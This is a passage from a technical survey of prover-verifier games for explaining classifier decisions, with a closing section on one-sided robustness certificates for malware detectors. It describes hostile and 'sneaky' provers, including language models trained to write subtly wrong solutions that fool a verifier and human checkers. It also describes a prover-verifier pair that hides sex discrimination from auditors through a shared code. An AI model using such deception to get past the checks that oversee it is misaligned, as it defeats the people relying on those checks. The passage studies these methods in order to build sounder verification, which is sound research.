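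| Kinds of fish, and of fruit | Both errors | $\kappa$ | True precision | Guaranteed precision | With $\kappa$ wrongly set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.143 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.040 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the verifier is complete and sound on 99% of each class, but the evidence is still uninformative. High completeness and soundness therefore guarantee informative features only if $\kappa$ is small.

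Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is at most the largest number of features that any one input contains. For square cut-outs of a fixed size, this maximum is roughly the number of pixels. A 784-pixel picture would then need a soundness error of about 1 in 8,000 to keep the last term of the bound near 0.1. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels and is useless in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm that a given dataset has a small $\kappa$.

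An average precision can also hide poor features. If the average is 0.96, Markov's inequality guarantees that at least 80% of inputs come with a feature whose precision is 0.8 or more. It gives no such guarantee for the other 20%.

### The same guarantee can mean different things for the two classes

Theorem 2.11 gives one number for both classes together. But its proof treats the classes separately and averages them only at the end. Before that step, it shows that the features shown for class $l$ have an average precision of at least

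$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r_l}{1 + r_l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha\,(1-\epsilon_c)} \cdot \frac{P_{-l}}{P_l},$$

where $P_l$ is the share of inputs in class $l$. The last factor is large for a rare class. Suppose a bank accepts 5% of applications, both errors are 2%, and $\kappa = \alpha = 1$. Theorem 2.11 guarantees an average precision of 0.96. For the features that support a rejection, the formula above gives 0.98, but for those that support an acceptance it gives only 0.70. The reason is the one that makes positive results unreliable when doctors screen for a rare disease. Even a small share of the many rejected applicants is a large number next to the few accepted ones.

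The precision of the evidence can differ between classes even if the classes are the same size. Suppose the invented images are changed so that class −1 has seven images, each with a different fish, and class 1 has one image with all seven fish and six images with a tree. The verifier answers −1 to a fish and 1 to a tree. A tree has a precision of 1 because class −1 has no trees, but each fish again has a precision of only 1/2.

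All the errors occur on the image with seven fish. Over the worse class, both errors are 1/7, $\kappa$ is 7, and Theorem 2.11 guarantees an average precision of only 0.32. If we put each class's errors into the formula from the proof, it guarantees 6/7 for class 1, where the true value is 13/14, and 1/2 for class −1, which is the true value. An auditor who reports the errors for each class can therefore show that the evidence is well founded for one kind of decision but not for the other, which readers can't tell from the single number.

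Each of these guarantees combines measurements from both classes. The quality of evidence for acceptances depends on completeness among accepted inputs and soundness among rejected ones, because a feature is poor evidence for an acceptance if it also appears in rejected inputs. For rejections, the two classes are swapped.

### A weak hostile prover makes bad evidence look good

Soundness is only as trustworthy as the hostile prover that measures it. If that prover is incompetent, the verifier will seem sound. The relative success rate corrects for this. Let $F_l^*$ be the inputs that contain some feature with which the helpful prover has convinced the verifier of class $l$. Then

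$$\alpha = \min_{l}\ \frac{\mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_{-l}}[A(\widehat M(x)) = l \mid x \in F_l^*]}{\mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_l}[A(M(x)) = l \mid x \in F_l^*]}.$$

The numerator is how often the hostile prover gets a wrong answer on inputs that contain a feature it could copy from the helpful prover. The denominator is how often the helpful prover gets the right answer on inputs that contain such a feature. The hostile prover only has to find the kind of features the helpful prover uses, about as often as the helpful prover does, rather than every possible deception.

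When there are few features, the hostile prover can try every possible choice of evidence. If an applicant's record has 14 entries and the evidence consists of seven, there are 3,432 choices. For photographs, the hostile prover has to search by some shortcut, and Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large if this shortcut is at least as powerful as the helpful prover's. Likewise, an auditor who tests a company's system with their own hostile prover learns little if the company's prover is much stronger. With both error rates at 2%, balanced classes and $\kappa = 1$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the guaranteed precision from 0.96 to 0.81.

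In another constructed case, equally clever provers have very different chances of success. Every image in class −1 has exactly $k$ bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number $s$. Each of these images has a partner in class 1 that contains the same pixels among many other bright ones. The helpful prover shows all $k$ bright pixels for class −1 and any $k + 1$ bright pixels for class 1. The verifier chooses class 1 if it sees $k + 1$ pixels and class −1 if the values add up to $s$, and it is always right.

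The evidence for class −1 is uninformative because the same pixels also occur in the partner image. To exploit this, the hostile prover must find $k$ pixels that add up to $s$ among all the bright pixels of a class-1 image, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. The helpful prover does not have to search, since its images contain no other bright pixels. The measured soundness is excellent and $\alpha$ is close to 0. Only class −1 is affected, and the evidence for class 1 is perfect because no image in class −1 has $k + 1$ bright pixels.

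### How hard it is to exploit the correlation

A dataset may have a large $\kappa$ that no prover and verifier learn to use. Wäldchen studies a dishonest company that controls both the helpful prover and the verifier, and wants to make the features as uninformative as possible while still reaching a required completeness and soundness. He proves that finding the company's best strategy is NP-hard.

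The proof translates a known hard problem into this one. The hard problem is to find the $k$ people in a network who have the most friendships among them. For each person, the proof creates an input outside the class. For each friendship, it creates two inputs inside the class and two features that both inputs contain. One feature is honest and occurs in no other input, so its precision is 1. The other is deceptive and also occurs in the inputs of the two friends, so its precision is 1/2.

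The required completeness is so high that the verifier must accept every feature the helpful prover uses. The required soundness allows it to fail on at most $k$ inputs outside the class. Each deceptive feature counts two people's inputs toward this limit, but features from friendships within the same small group share the same few inputs. The company can therefore deceive the most by finding the $k$ people with the most friendships among them.

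Even an approximate solution is hard to find if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, about how hard it is to detect unusually dense groups in random networks, is true. In that case, with $m$ possible features, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of $m^{1/8 - \epsilon}$ of the greatest possible deception, for any $\epsilon > 0$. In a variant of the problem, the features must be uninformative to a fixed degree, and the goal is the best soundness, so that an auditor notices as little as possible. Under a stronger conjecture, the exponent for this variant rises to $1/4 - \epsilon$.

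This protection is weaker than it may seem. The eighth root grows so slowly that the factor is only about 10 for 100 million features, while Wäldchen notes that the gap between the deception an auditor would infer and the worst possible deception can be of the order of $m$ itself. The result also shows only that no efficient method succeeds on every dataset. Many datasets may still be easy to exploit, as the fish and fruit example clearly is. Wäldchen points out that training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people do it routinely.

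The proof also covers only one class at a time, with a verifier that accepts or refuses. Either class can be chosen, so the result applies to a game about acceptances and to a separate game about rejections. It does not cover the three-answer verifier, which would require the company to meet its targets in both classes at once.

### Why debate does not give the same guarantee

In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two provers argue for opposite answers and the verifier hears both before deciding. This also seems to treat the two classes equally, but Wäldchen and colleagues show that the verifier in such a debate can be perfectly complete and sound even when each feature is uninformative on its own.

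A small version of their example has six inputs in a ring, alternating between class 1 and class −1. Each input has two features and shares one with each neighbour, so every feature occurs once in each class and has precision 1/2. The helpful prover always shows the feature that the input shares with its clockwise neighbour. If the hostile prover shows the other feature, the two together identify the input and hence its class. If the hostile prover shows the same feature or nothing, the verifier treats the one feature it receives as the clockwise one, which again identifies the input. The hostile prover can therefore never cause an error.

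The trick works because the verifier never has to decide on the hostile prover's evidence alone. In the game with three answers, it does have to, and its best strategy on this ring has errors $\epsilon_c = \epsilon_s = 1/3$. With $\kappa = 2$, Theorem 2.11 guarantees a precision of at least 1/6, and the actual precision is 1/2. These poor scores show that the evidence is weak, whereas the debate scores are perfect and don't reveal the weakness. A comparable guarantee for debate would need further restrictions on the verifier's strategy or on the data.

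Another design gives the selected features to a cooperative classifier and the rest of the input to an adversary, which should then be unable to name the class. This design also fails on the fish and fruit example. When a picture contains a single object, the prover removes it and leaves the adversary no evidence of the class, so the adversary can recognise only the two crowded images.

### Many classes, one at a time

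Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, extend the game to any number $K$ of classes. A separate program first translates each image into a list of concepts, such as "small" or "metal". The provers select a few of these concepts, and the verifier names one of the $K$ classes or abstains. (The paper calls this last option the "rejection class".)

Since the theorems cover only two classes, they apply them to one class $k$ at a time and treat all the others as "not $k$". The errors for class $k$ are

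$$\epsilon_c^{(k)} = \mathbb P[\,A(M(x)) \ne k \mid y = k\,], \qquad \epsilon_s^{(k)} = \mathbb P[\,A(\widehat M(x)) = k \mid y \ne k\,],$$

where $y$ is the true class of $x$. The bound for class $k$ is then

$$\text{average precision for class } k \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c^{(k)} - \frac{u_k}{1 - \epsilon_c^{(k)} + u_k/B_k}, \qquad u_k = \frac{\kappa_k\,\epsilon_s^{(k)}}{\alpha_k},$$

with a correlation, relative success rate and imbalance for each class. As in the two-class theorem, the errors that enter the bound are those of the worse side, $k$ or "not $k$". Evidence for "not $k$" is always evidence for some other class. To show that a picture is not a cat, the prover shows that it is a dog, which is enough because each picture has only one class.

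The errors can be measured on test data, and $B_k$ follows from how often each label occurs. But Turan and colleagues state that $\kappa_k$ and $\alpha_k$ cannot in general be estimated from data. They cite the similarity of the two provers' networks as a reason to expect $\alpha_k$ to be close to 1, and they measured soundness only against the hostile prover they trained. They therefore present the theorem as motivation for their design and do not calculate guaranteed precisions for their experiments.

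They do suggest that $\kappa_k$ is at most the largest number of active concepts in any input. That would follow from the earlier limit if the prover showed one concept at a time, but their prover shows a set of concepts, and an input contains far more sets than concepts. Suppose one input outside class $k$ has 12 active concepts, and class $k$ has one input for each choice of six of them. Each of these 924 choices can serve as a feature, so $\kappa_k$ is at least 924.

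The bounds for individual classes also do not combine into a guarantee about the verifier's final choice among all $K$ classes, as Turan and colleagues acknowledge. They become harder to use as $K$ grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, almost any two inputs are both outside class $k$, so features that carry no information about $k$ already have an average precision of 0.998. The bound can exceed this only if the completeness error is below 0.2%.

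## What experiments with trained provers found

The theorems about provers and verifiers contain the asymmetric feature correlation and the hostile prover's relative success rate, two quantities that nobody can in general measure on real data. Researchers have therefore trained provers and verifiers on product reviews, handwritten digits, census records, photographs and school mathematics to see how good the evidence is. Most of them publish one figure for all classes together. Readers can't tell from that figure whether rejections are as well supported as acceptances, so it matters how the researchers computed it.

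### Praise and complaints in the same review

In 2019, Chang and colleagues tested their six-player game on customer reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". The trained provers make their two selections from each new review without knowing its true label.

Chang and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, using 10,000 reviews rated four and 10,000 rated two for each product type. They chose these middling ratings because such reviews often contain both praise and complaints. To check the selections, they used reviews whose writers had listed "pros" and "cons" under separate headings, and treated the text under each heading as the correct evidence for the corresponding label.

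| Reviews | Evidence for | Share of the review selected | Selected words that lie in the marked text | Marked words selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | the true label | 20.9% | 68.7% | 31.9% |
| Books | the opposite label | 15.2% | 72.2% | 20.2% |
| Electronics | the true label | 21.2% | 70.0% | 34.7% |
| Electronics | the opposite label | 10.2% | 76.4% | 13.6% |

The words selected for the opposite label were slightly more likely to be in the right place, but the provers found fewer of the words they should have found. This is partly because Chang and colleagues tuned the provers so that evidence for the true label filled about 20% of a review, and did not control the length of the other selection. They also used the marked reviews to choose the best of several settings, which inflates the scores of every method they compared.

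One rival method trained a separate prover for each label against a fixed classifier, with no hostile prover. Its selections were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate in all four rows. But for the opposite label it selected more text and so found more of the marked words.

These results are reported separately for the true label and the opposite one, but not for positive and negative labels. Of the marked electronics reviews, 261 were positive and 51 negative, so the opposite-label figures mostly describe complaints in favourable reviews. The imbalance is greater in a second dataset, of beer reviews. For comments on a beer's appearance, 76.2% of the selected words lay in text that people had marked, but 923 of the marked reviews were positive and only 13 negative, so this figure gives almost no information about evidence for a negative label.

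Chang and colleagues also asked people to guess the label from the selected words, with the rest of the review blacked out. For beers and hotels, participants had to name both the sentiment and the aspect, such as a hotel's location, so a random guess would succeed one time in six. Evidence for the true label succeeded if they got both right, and evidence for the opposite label succeeded if they named the right aspect but the wrong sentiment. For hotel service, evidence for the true label succeeded 78% of the time and evidence for the opposite label succeeded 36% of the time. For hotel cleanliness, the rates were 52% and 8%.

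The figure was 8% because the selected words persuaded 62% of participants of the wrong sentiment about cleanliness, but only 13% could tell that cleanliness was the subject. Reviewers usually say little about cleanliness and say it without reservations, so the provers took words from other parts of the review. The same happened with a beer whose appearance the reviewer had liked. The prover supported the positive label with "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", but supported the negative label with "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth.

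A prover that must select something for each class will do so even when the input contains no evidence for that class. For example, if a couple meet all the bank's conditions, nothing in their file supports a rejection, but a prover for rejections would still select a paper from it. The prover's selection is therefore useful only together with the verifier's judgement of it.

### Precision on handwritten digits

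People can judge whether selected words look sensible, but they can't tell how often the same words occur in the other class. In 2024, Wäldchen and colleagues measured this directly on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one verifier to tell 2s from 4s and another to tell 6s from 9s. The provers could show only a fixed number of pixels from each image.

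Images this simple often share a small set of pixels, so one can find every image that contains a given feature and count how many belong to the same class. For example, the pixels that the helpful prover chose from an image of a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and those it chose from an image of a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the average precision with the value their theorem guarantees. To calculate the guarantee, they had to assume that the asymmetric feature correlation is small and that the hostile prover is about as capable as the helpful one. Over ten training runs, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed value. The gap was small when the provers could show many pixels and large when they could show only a few.

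The accuracy of the guarantee also depended on the type of prover. Some provers were neural networks trained to pick pixels, and others ran a fresh search on every image. The guarantee was closest to the truth when both provers used the same method. When the helpful prover was a network and the hostile one was a search, the guarantee was too pessimistic, because the search could look for weaknesses in the test images themselves, while the network had to rely on its training.

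These results fit the assumption of a small correlation, but they cover only two pairs of digits, and Wäldchen and colleagues say the assumption needs testing on more datasets.

Another experiment with the digits 1 to 5 confirmed that the hostile prover is necessary. Without it, the verifier made few errors even when the selected pixels carried little information about the digit, because the prover's choice of pixels worked as a code. With a hostile prover and a soundness above 95%, the code disappeared, and the verifier made more errors when it received few pixels.

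### How a verifier neglects one class

According to Wäldchen and colleagues, the guarantee is so weak for small numbers of pixels partly because the verifier's completeness tends to drop on one of the two digits while staying high on the other.

A few pixels are often compatible with both a 6 and a 9, so the verifier cannot identify both digits reliably without the hostile prover exploiting it. Training minimises a loss averaged over all images, so the failures need not be split equally between the digits. Failing on every 9 can produce the same average loss as failing on half of the 9s and half of the 6s. Never answering "9" even improves soundness on the 6s, since the hostile prover then cannot make the verifier classify a 6 as a 9.

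Suppose one verifier recognises 98% of the 6s and 30% of the 9s from the helpful prover's evidence, and another recognises 64% of each. If there are equally many 6s and 9s, both have an average completeness of 64%, but the lowest completeness on either class is 30% for the first verifier and 64% for the second.

This difference also affects the guaranteed precision, which is 0.24 for the first verifier and 0.61 for the second if the soundness error is 2% for both digits and the other constants in the theorem equal 1. Using the average completeness in the formula would give 0.61 for both. A guarantee of 0.24 is worthless because, when the two classes are equally common, pixels that carry no information already have a precision of 0.5.

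The worst-class figure shows that there is a problem, but not which class it affects. If we apply the formula from the theorem's proof to each class separately, the first verifier's evidence has a guaranteed precision of 0.96 for 6s and 0.24 for 9s. Wäldchen and colleagues plot only one combined bound for each pair of digits.

A low guarantee also does not mean that the selected pixels are poor evidence. Precision depends on which images contain those pixels, not on the verifier's answers. The helpful prover may show a part of a 9 that is good evidence but that the verifier no longer recognises, so the measured precision can stay well above the guarantee.

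Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training loss to keep completeness equal across the classes. They also tried training a separate network for each digit. Each network produced evidence for its digit on every image, even when that digit was wrong. Training was considerably less stable than with the other designs, although they had expected it to be more stable.

### A classifier that accepts only men

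Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest company could hide the real reason for its decisions. They used the Census Income dataset, which describes people by features such as education, occupation and weekly working hours. They trained a verifier to accept men and reject women. The helpful prover could show one feature per person. The test set contained 9,826 people, half of them men and half women.

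The experiment varied the penalty given to the helpful prover for showing the feature "sex" and the weight on soundness. This weight is the share of the verifier's training loss that comes from the hostile prover.

| Weight on soundness | Penalty for showing "sex" | What the helpful prover showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | accurate decisions, visible bias |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | accurate decisions, hidden bias, low soundness |
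| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | accurate decisions, visible bias |
| 0.67 | 10 | other features | accuracy of 0.45 |

In the second row, the prover and the verifier shared a code. Every record contains both an education level and working hours, so the prover could send a signal by choosing which of the two to show. To anyone reading the explanations, the company would seem to accept people for their education and reject others for their working hours. A hostile prover can break the code by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education.

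Once soundness counted, the prover no longer gained from using the code. With the moderate penalty, it went back to showing "sex" and accepted the penalty. With the high penalty, it hid the feature, but the verifier then classified only 45% of people correctly. So either the bias became visible, the hostile prover could exploit the code, or the decisions became inaccurate.

Ordinary explanation methods gave no such protection. Wäldchen and colleagues trained conventional networks to separate men from women while keeping "sex" out of the explanations, and tested them with six popular methods that score the importance of each feature. In every case the method did not strongly highlight "sex", yet the network was more than 98% accurate, compared with only 75% for a network that had no access to the feature.

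Wäldchen and colleagues describe an accuracy of 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. That does not quite follow, because the verifier can abstain. They kept only models with a soundness of at least 0.9, and the hostile prover can use any feature that misleads the verifier when the helpful prover shows it. So if the hostile prover missed little, the verifier is wrong in at most about a tenth of cases, and most of the 55% it does not get right must be abstentions. A verifier that is right 45% of the time, wrong at most about 10% of the time and otherwise abstains is still sorting people by sex. The effect on applicants depends on how the company treats those on whom the verifier abstains, and on whether they are mostly men or mostly women, which accuracy alone cannot show.

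The experiment also left out marital status and "relationship" (whose values include "husband" and "wife"), which are both closely tied to sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, the verifier reached a completeness of 71% under the high penalty, mostly by relying on "relationship". This doesn't contradict the theory, since being a wife is good evidence that a person is a woman. The game can force the company to show informative features, but someone else has to decide which of them it may use.

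### Concepts instead of pixels

In 2026, Turan and colleagues extended the game from small inputs, the census records and digits, to larger images by letting the provers choose from a list of concepts rather than from pixels. They tested this on five datasets. CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7 contain computer-generated scenes of simple objects. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k contain photographs of 100 and 1,000 kinds of things. COCOLogic combines photographs with logical rules about what they show.

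For the computer-generated scenes, the provers selected 12 of 64 entries that described the objects. For the photographs, they selected 32 of 10,000 short phrases, each scored by the vision-language model CLIP for how well it matched the photograph. Turan and colleagues compared the results with those of provers that selected pixels and of linear models that take a weighted sum of the concepts. The figures are percentages, averaged over 10 or 20 training runs.

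| Dataset | Concept provers: completeness | Concept provers: soundness | Pixel provers: completeness | Pixel provers: soundness | Linear concept model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.9 | 100.00 | 96.6 | 99.99 | 95.4 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.9 | 100.00 | 97.6 | 99.88 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 15.3 | 96.31 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet-1k | 67.0 | 99.94 | 35.1 | 99.65 | 68.6 |
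| COCOLogic | 75.4 | 97.87 | 42.6 | 97.70 | 58.8 |

Concepts made little difference for the simple scenes but a large difference for the photographs. However, the pixel provers had a hard task. On CIFAR-100 they could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, while the concept provers could show 32 phrases that CLIP had already matched to the whole picture. Some of the phrases are also class names. For example, "crate" was one of the concepts selected most often for ImageNet's class "crate".

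The advantage over linear models comes partly from the verifier's ability to combine concepts in ways that a weighted sum cannot. In a separate test of whether a picture contained exactly one blue shape, a linear model was right 68% of the time and a small neural network 98%. Playing the game lowers accuracy somewhat. Before the provers joined the training, the verifier saw all 10,000 concepts and scored 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet, about 3 and 10 points higher than with 32 selected concepts.

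All these figures are for the classes combined. Turan and colleagues define a completeness and a soundness error for each class but do not estimate them. Because the ImageNet test set has equally many images of each class, the 67% completeness could come from a verifier that recognises about two thirds of the images in every class, or from one that recognises 670 classes perfectly and never names the other 330. The MNIST results are a reason to check which is closer to the truth, especially when the provers can select very little. With four concepts instead of 32, completeness on ImageNet fell to 56%.

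With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, completeness averaged 71% over the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Nine runs near 78% and one near 7% would produce these numbers, so at least one run probably failed almost completely. Reporting only an average, whether over runs or over classes, can hide a failure.

High soundness is also easy to misread, because abstentions count as sound. On CIFAR-100, the pixel provers' verifier had a soundness of 96% but recognised only 15% of the images. Still, soundness is not automatic. When Turan and colleagues trained the verifier with no weight on the hostile prover, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet.

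A final experiment tested the effect of a misleading cue in the training data. In one version of the CLEVR-Hans scenes, details such as grey cubes appear with a particular class during training but not in the test. With no clean training images, the game did not reliably help. Turan and colleagues describe their system as the most accurate in this setting, but in their results for the three-class version, an ordinary nonlinear model did better, by 95.0% to 94.2%. After they replaced 1% of the training and validation images with clean ones, their system led by 97.1% to 94.8%.

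A few clean images matter because they let the hostile prover show a grey cube from another class. Without them, grey cubes have a precision of 1 in the training data, like water in the collection of boat photographs. Evidence that perfectly separates a bank's past acceptances from its past rejections can therefore still fail on new applicants.

### Provers that write solutions

In the experiments so far, the provers select parts of an input. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had them write the evidence instead. The provers were OpenAI language models that solved grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier was a smaller language model that judged whether a solution was correct, so the two classes are correct and incorrect solutions.

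One model played both provers. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Training alternated between the verifier and the prover over several rounds. Each new verifier learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the earlier provers.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people can check. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, and by the end about as well as those of the original model. However, the helpful prover solved the problems less accurately than the model trained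 only for correct answers, a loss the paper calls a legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues report several results separately for correct and incorrect solutions, or for the helpful and sneaky provers. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually produced incorrect solutions that the verifier scored at least as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds it struggled to do this and needed more training to find convincing errors. To check that the verifier had improved, they trained new hostile provers from scratch. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three types of attack from the second round on, for as long as the attacks ran. When the verifier was trained with a thousandth, two of the three types kept succeeding until a late round.

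The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. When GPT-4 rated each part of these solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low. The errors had shrunk to a single bad step in an otherwise sound argument.

A verifier must find every step of a solution correct to accept it, but one bad step is enough to refute it. Likewise, the bank with ten requirements accepts an application only if it meets all ten, and one unmet requirement is enough for a rejection.

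### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work. They first trained a "solver" solely for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the "translator", rewrote each solution in a form the verifier could check, and had to keep the solver's answer. A hostile translator argued for wrong answers.

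On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, accuracy was only 22.3%. However, Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did, and they stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round because the hostile prover no longer caught up. They also note that the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof. The gap between 57% and 22% therefore probably overstates the benefit of dividing the work.

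These accuracies pool all the problems and don't measure how easy the solutions are to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, but they print sample solutions and observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. One sample suggests that shorter solutions are not always easier to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The hostile translator writes essentially the same steps and gives the answer as 126. Both omit the addition, 42 + 126, that would show a reader which answer is right.

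The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the faithful translator has to justify those wrong answers too. During training, Kim and Lee penalized such a translation if it convinced the verifier more than the translator's other attempts at the same problem. But they penalized it more heavily if it convinced the verifier less, so the translator never gained by making the solver's mistake plain.

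### Whether a "no" comes with evidence

In both language-model games, every prover tries to get a solution accepted, and none argues that a solution is wrong. The verifier can give a low score without identifying a bad step, and no other player identifies one.

The definitions in both papers are one-sided in the same way. A perfect verifier must refuse every incorrect solution, but the only correct solutions it must accept are those written by the helpful prover or faithful translator. It may refuse a correct solution that someone else wrote in an unfamiliar style. A refusal therefore means "not shown", as it does for any one-class verifier. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, so a low score is some evidence of an error. But the score is a statistical judgement and gives a person nothing to check.

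A "no" can still be supported indirectly. Each of these problems has exactly one right answer, so a convincing proof that the library lent 168 books is also a reason to reject 126, although it does not show where the argument for 126 went wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a more direct route, in which the sneaky prover's solutions could help train critique models, which look for errors in another model's work. A critique that points to the bad step would give the verifier's rejection its own evidence, and there would usually be much less to check than in the whole solution.

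## What robustness certificates built for one class can and cannot prove

A hostile prover can only choose which parts of an input to show, but the author of a malicious program can alter the input itself. Changing a few bytes may make a detector classify the program as harmless although it still does the same damage. A robustness certificate protects against this by proving a distance within which no change to the input alters the decision. It lets every feature change by a limited amount, whereas a sufficient reason fixes some features exactly and lets the others take any value.

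Most methods for computing such certificates work for either class. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, argue that often only one "sensitive" class needs certificates, together with good accuracy on the other. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail, never the reverse, and attackers' aims are similarly one-sided in malware, financial fraud and false insurance claims. In a malware detector the positive answer is "malware", so an acceptance is a file the detector flags, and a rejection is a file it passes as harmless.

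Certificates for flagged files are enough only if attackers always want malware to pass as benign. Someone who wanted antivirus programs to block a competitor's product would instead try to get a harmless file flagged, and these certificates would not help.

### A tangent lies below the curve

Suppose a detector computes a score $g(x)$ and flags a file if the score is positive. To certify a flagged file, we need a lower bound on the score of every file near it. Pfrommer and colleagues get one by making $g$ convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The tangent at any point of such a graph lies on or below the whole graph. For any other input $y$,

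$$g(y) \;\ge\; g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot(y-x) \;\ge\; g(x) - \|\nabla g(x)\|_*\,\|y-x\|,$$

where $\nabla g(x)$ is the slope at $x$ and $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures its size in the way that matches the chosen distance. If distance is the sum of the changes to all features (the $\ell_1$ distance), the matching size is the steepest slope in any single feature, because an attacker lowers the tangent fastest by spending the whole change on that feature. The right-hand side stays positive as long as $y$ is closer to $x$ than $g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$, so that ratio is a safe radius.

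A convex score alone is restrictive, so the design first passes the input through a fixed feature map $\varphi$. Its Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Dividing by this factor turns a safe radius for the mapped features into one for the original input:

$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}.$$

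A neural network is convex in its inputs if it uses the ReLU function, $\max\{0, z\}$, and has no negative weights after the first layer. Computing the certificate then takes one forward pass through the network to get the score and one backward pass to get the slope.

For example, with a single feature and no feature map, $g(x) = x^2 - 1$ flags every $x$ below −1 or above 1. At $x = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the safe radius is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the certificate is correct but conservative, because the tangent reaches zero before the curve does.

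### The same tangent is useless for a rejection

At $x = 0$ the score is −1, so the detector classifies the file as harmless. To certify this decision, we need an upper bound on nearby scores, but the tangent at 0 gives only a lower bound of −1 everywhere.

No formula that uses only the score and the slope can fix this. The functions $x^2 - 1$, $100x^2 - 1$ and $10{,}000x^2 - 1$ are all convex and all have score −1 and slope 0 at 0, but their boundaries lie at distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A radius that is safe for every such function must be zero.

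This is the same contrast between minimising and maximising a score that separates acceptances from rejections for submodular classifiers. The contrast doesn't depend on what the classes mean. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that negating the score moves the certificates to the other class, so a designer can get certificates for harmless files instead of malware, but must choose the class before training.

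### Certificates in milliseconds

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their networks on four tasks: telling handwritten 3s from 8s, shirts from T-shirts, cats from dogs, and one family of malware from 24 others. In the last task, the single family stood in for harmless software, which licences generally prevent researchers from distributing. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the detector would flag real harmless files.

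Accuracy on the uncertified class matters in these comparisons because adding a constant to the score enlarges every certificate for flagged files. A detector that flags every file has infinite radii but is useless. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore set each method's threshold to make the method about equally accurate on both classes, and compared the certificates at that setting.

For the $\ell_1$ distance, the radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method on all four tasks. On the malware images, they were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. For straight-line distance, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise. When distance was measured by the largest change to any one pixel, a competing method designed for that measure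 did clearly better on the digits and the clothes.

The main advantage was speed. All the rival methods below can certify either class. The figures are average seconds per input.

| Method | Digits | Malware | Clothes | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Randomized smoothing (Gaussian) | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
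| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |

α,β-CROWN bounds a network's output by splitting the problem into cases. Its times are for checking one given radius rather than finding one, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave it a smaller network to keep the times down. Cayley layers have a known Lipschitz constant by construction. They were three times faster than the feature-convex network on the digits and about 25 times slower on the clothes and the pets, so certifying both classes is not always slow.

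### Whether small changes are the right threat

For the malware certificates, each pixel is one byte of the program, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ covers any rewriting of up to $r$ bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues concede that this is mainly an illustration, because an attacker can change many bytes without changing what the program does by reordering unrelated instructions.

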